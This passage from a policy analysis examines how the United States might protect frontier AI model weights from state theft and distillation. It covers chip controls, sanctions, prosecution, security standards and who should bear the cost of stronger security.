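States that already use rented models for espionage would very probably use stolen ones too. There is much less evidence about use in war. Mahmood writes that in April 2026 Iran attacked American forces with weapons that used Chinese AI made with stolen US technology. If that is right, it would be the clearest known case of exploitation. But Mahmood cites only one source for the claim and doesn't name the weapons or the model, or explain how anyone traced the AI to American technology.

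Mahmood's account of another case is a reason for caution. Mahmood writes that Linwei Ding collaborated with Chinese intelligence officers, but the judge found no sign that his colleagues in China had government ties.

The argument for spending doesn't depend on the Iranian case, because a rival that uses stolen models itself can become stronger and harm the United States that way. Espionage alone could justify protecting models that are unusually good at hacking.

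### What secrecy costs

Besides slowing research, tighter security can give companies an excuse to hide dangers. According to Mahmood, security staff at AI companies say their employers discouraged them from telling policymakers about major weaknesses. The government also keeps information secret. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) noted in October that the Trump administration had not published its framework for AI models, so outsiders were unsure which models it covered.

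Toner replies that the public rarely needs the information a thief wants most. Companies can keep their weights, model designs and training recipes secret while disclosing the following:

- the results of tests for dangerous abilities
- the goals they train their models to pursue
- their reasons for thinking their safeguards are good enough
- how far AI has taken over their own research

The two kinds of information overlap slightly. If a test shows that an unreleased model excels at hacking, spies who learn the result will know which model to steal. Toner would send such results to the government or an independent auditor instead of publishing them. Toner and Mahmood both want Congress to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. Without that protection, a company could use its new security rules to punish the employees who know where its security is weak.

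### Suspicion of Chinese-born researchers

Mahmood cites an estimate that about 38 percent of top AI researchers at American companies earned their first degrees in China. Mahmood infers that they are probably Chinese nationals, notes that Chinese law requires citizens to help state intelligence, and warns of a "tremendous insider threat posed by unvetted foreign nationals." But where researchers studied doesn't establish their current citizenship, and the law isn't evidence that anyone has helped Chinese intelligence.

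Critics cite the Justice Department's China Initiative as a worrying precedent. The department started it in 2018 to pursue economic espionage, but many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed ties to China rather than theft. Prosecutors charged the MIT engineer Gang Chen in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. Critics said the program treated Chinese ancestry as grounds for suspicion. Matthew Olsen, the official who ended it in February 2022, said he had found no sign of bias in the department's decisions but accepted that the program had created a harmful perception of bias.

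A ban based on origin would also be a crude security measure. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 380 of them educated in China, and one of the 380 is a spy. If the company removed all 380, it would lose 379 honest researchers and still be exposed to disloyal employees from elsewhere.

Toner instead wants careful checks on only the people who have access to the most sensitive secrets. State employment law may discourage such checks, so Toner asks Congress to consider removing the legal barriers. Applying the same checks to everyone with the same access would answer much of the objection, though investigators could still treat some people more harshly than others.

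In June 2026, the Commerce Department took the much cruder step of telling Anthropic to get a license before giving foreigners, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30.

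### Why companies would spend too little

A company has good reasons to guard its models, since it could lose customers and contracts if they were stolen. But it doesn't bear the whole loss if an adversary uses a stolen model to break into government networks.

Suppose the theft of a model would cost the country $100 billion, the developer would bear a tenth of that, and better security would cut the chance of theft by 5 percentage points.

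- Value to the country: 0.05 × $100 billion = $5 billion
- Value to the company: 0.05 × $10 billion = $0.5 billion

If the security costs $2 billion, the country comes out $3 billion ahead. The company would lose $1.5 billion by buying it, so it won't unless the government requires it to or pays at least that much of the cost. But a company would buy a $100 million program without help, and SL3's security staff would cost a company with 4,000 employees roughly that much. The argument for public money is therefore strongest at SL4 and SL5, where the costs are higher and the attackers are states.

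The result depends heavily on the assumption that better security would cut the chance of theft by 5 percentage points. If the cut were only 1 point, it would be worth $1 billion to the country, too little to justify spending $2 billion. The 5-point figure is the least certain number in the calculation, because RAND's experts could not agree on whether any defense would seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. The developer's share of the loss is also a guess.

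One company's spending also does little to protect the country if its competitors remain exposed. Suppose three companies have equally good models, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year.

| Who improves security | Chance that at least one company loses its weights |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 49% |
| One company, to a 5% chance | 39% |
| All three, to a 5% chance each | 14% |

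This supports Mahmood's proposal that Congress have the Pentagon set minimum standards for every American AI developer, whether or not it sells to the military.

Some useful help would cost the government very little. The Cipher Brief argues that companies need intelligence about who is targeting them, which only the government can collect. Toner reports that company lawyers advise against sharing too much about attacks with competitors, in case it breaks antitrust law. The Justice Department could issue guidance clarifying what companies may share. The government could also ensure that delays in granting security clearances don't keep AI companies' staff from seeing relevant warnings. These steps should come before any large new program.

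### Chip controls

Export controls on chips limit what Chinese developers can train, whether or not they steal anything or get caught. Chipmakers bear most of the cost.

The Commerce Department announced its latest chip controls on November 16, 2026. The rule restricts chips for foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies and requires new licenses for advanced chips sold to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The commerce secretary considers these countries unusually likely to let chips be diverted elsewhere. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that companies with pending sales have 90 days to get the licenses, and that the department imposed the rule without asking for public comment.

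The administration also loosened export controls on chips in January. It stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese commercial buyers, and began judging each application separately. Sixteen H200s can run a model the size of K3, so these sales could give a thief the hardware to run a stolen model. Smuggling weakens the controls further. Just Security cites a senior US official who said in February that the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips.

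Chip controls slow companies that train large models, but only better security at the developer can keep an intelligence service from stealing a model's weights.

### Sanctions and blacklists

Just Security proposes punishing distillation in three stages. The Commerce Department would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on its export blacklist, the Entity List. The president would then bar American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training, and impose sanctions on the engineers and account resellers involved. Full blocking sanctions on the three AI companies would come last. At each stage, Washington would say what they had to do to end the pressure.

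China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. The United States can't yet separate heavy rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, in meaningful quantities. By June 2026, fear of a wider dispute had already kept DeepSeek off the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the delay also covered the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that an interagency committee had approved for listing.

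Z.AI's case suggests that a listing has limited effects. The Commerce Department listed the company, then called Zhipu, in January 2025. In September 2026 American agencies accused it of large-scale distillation, and in November it released another large model. The list restricts what American suppliers may sell, but a listed company can still buy American models' answers through a reseller that hides the buyer's identity. Some Chinese companies have also set up new subsidiaries within weeks of being listed to carry on the restricted business.

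### Prosecution and agreements

Prosecution works best against people within reach of American courts. Besides Ding's case, Mahmood cites that of Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer who recruited insiders at aviation companies. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018, and an American jury convicted him in 2021. An engineer who distills Claude from an office in China doesn't have to risk arrest abroad. A conviction also comes after the loss, and Ding's sentence of less than a year may not do much to deter other insiders.

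In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions over the following year, but American officials later accused China of breaking its promise. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage, so an intelligence agency that stole an AI model for its own use might not have violated it.

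Compliance with a new agreement would be easier to verify for distillation than for weight theft, because developers can see at least some of the distillers' traffic on their own servers. Chinese regulators told American officials in July 2026 that they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft, so a limited deal may be possible. Pursuing one would cost little, but Washington couldn't rely on it to protect weights, since a theft could go unnoticed for years.

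### What the government has funded and required

Federal policy in 2025 and 2026 relied mostly on guidance and voluntary cooperation. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the NSA's AI center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states.

Section 1513 of the act goes further by requiring the Pentagon to set security standards for the AI it buys. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the standards will cover weights, source code and the methods used to build the models, and will become conditions of Pentagon contracts. But they apply only to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon, and the Pentagon must weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slower development. The section also sets no deadline for putting the standards into effect.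 An earlier security program for defense contractors began with the fiscal 2020 defense act and wasn't final until the autumn of 2025.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that made it US policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries." The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals mainly with other matters, such as defending government networks and fixing software flaws. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order doesn't require companies to protect their weights, and it provides no money for doing so.

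Several bills in Congress touch on the problem:

- The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September, would make developers let the NSA test powerful models before release. Mills reports that the tests would look for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, which is a different question from how well a company guards the model.
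- The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, covers the Pentagon's suppliers of frontier models. Its list of "covered incidents" includes stolen weights, credible evidence of an attempted theft and infiltration by a foreign adversary.
- A bipartisan bill from October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidance against distillation, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

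Binding rules have had little success in the Senate, where Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. Lau and colleagues report that, in the same month, leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord with the president on the safety of frontier models.

The most direct requirement is in Illinois, which from January 1, 2027 will require large frontier developers to protect their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorized access, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. California's law, in force since January 2026, makes developers publish their plans for managing risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A penalty of that size would not persuade a company to spend $2 billion on security. The federal government could also challenge the state laws. In December 2025, Trump created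 a task force to fight state AI rules that his administration considers too burdensome.

### Who would pay

The public record shows no federal fund dedicated to securing frontier developers' models. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) reports that Congress used the defense act to authorize $150 million a year for two years for a related purpose, restricting American investment in sensitive Chinese technology, including AI.

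| Measure | Status | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| NSA guidance on theft and sabotage | Required by law | Taxpayers for the guidance, companies for following it |
| Pentagon security standards | Required by law, with no deadline | Contractors at first, then taxpayers through higher contract prices |
| Illinois rules on protecting weights | In force from January 2027 | Developers and their customers |
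| Federal standards for all developers | Proposed | Developers, unless Congress adds money |

Companies have a weak claim to public money for basic protection, which they need anyway to guard a valuable product. Their claim is stronger when the government asks them to withstand a foreign intelligence service, because most of the benefit then goes to the country.

Requiring the same protection of every developer would hurt small ones most. SL3 requires at least two dozen security staff, or $12 million a year if each costs $500,000. That is a minor expense for OpenAI, but a startup with 100 employees would need one security specialist for every four people it already has. A sensible rule would apply only to developers with models worth a state's effort to steal. Those companies would pay for SL3 themselves, and taxpayers would share the cost of SL4 and SL5.
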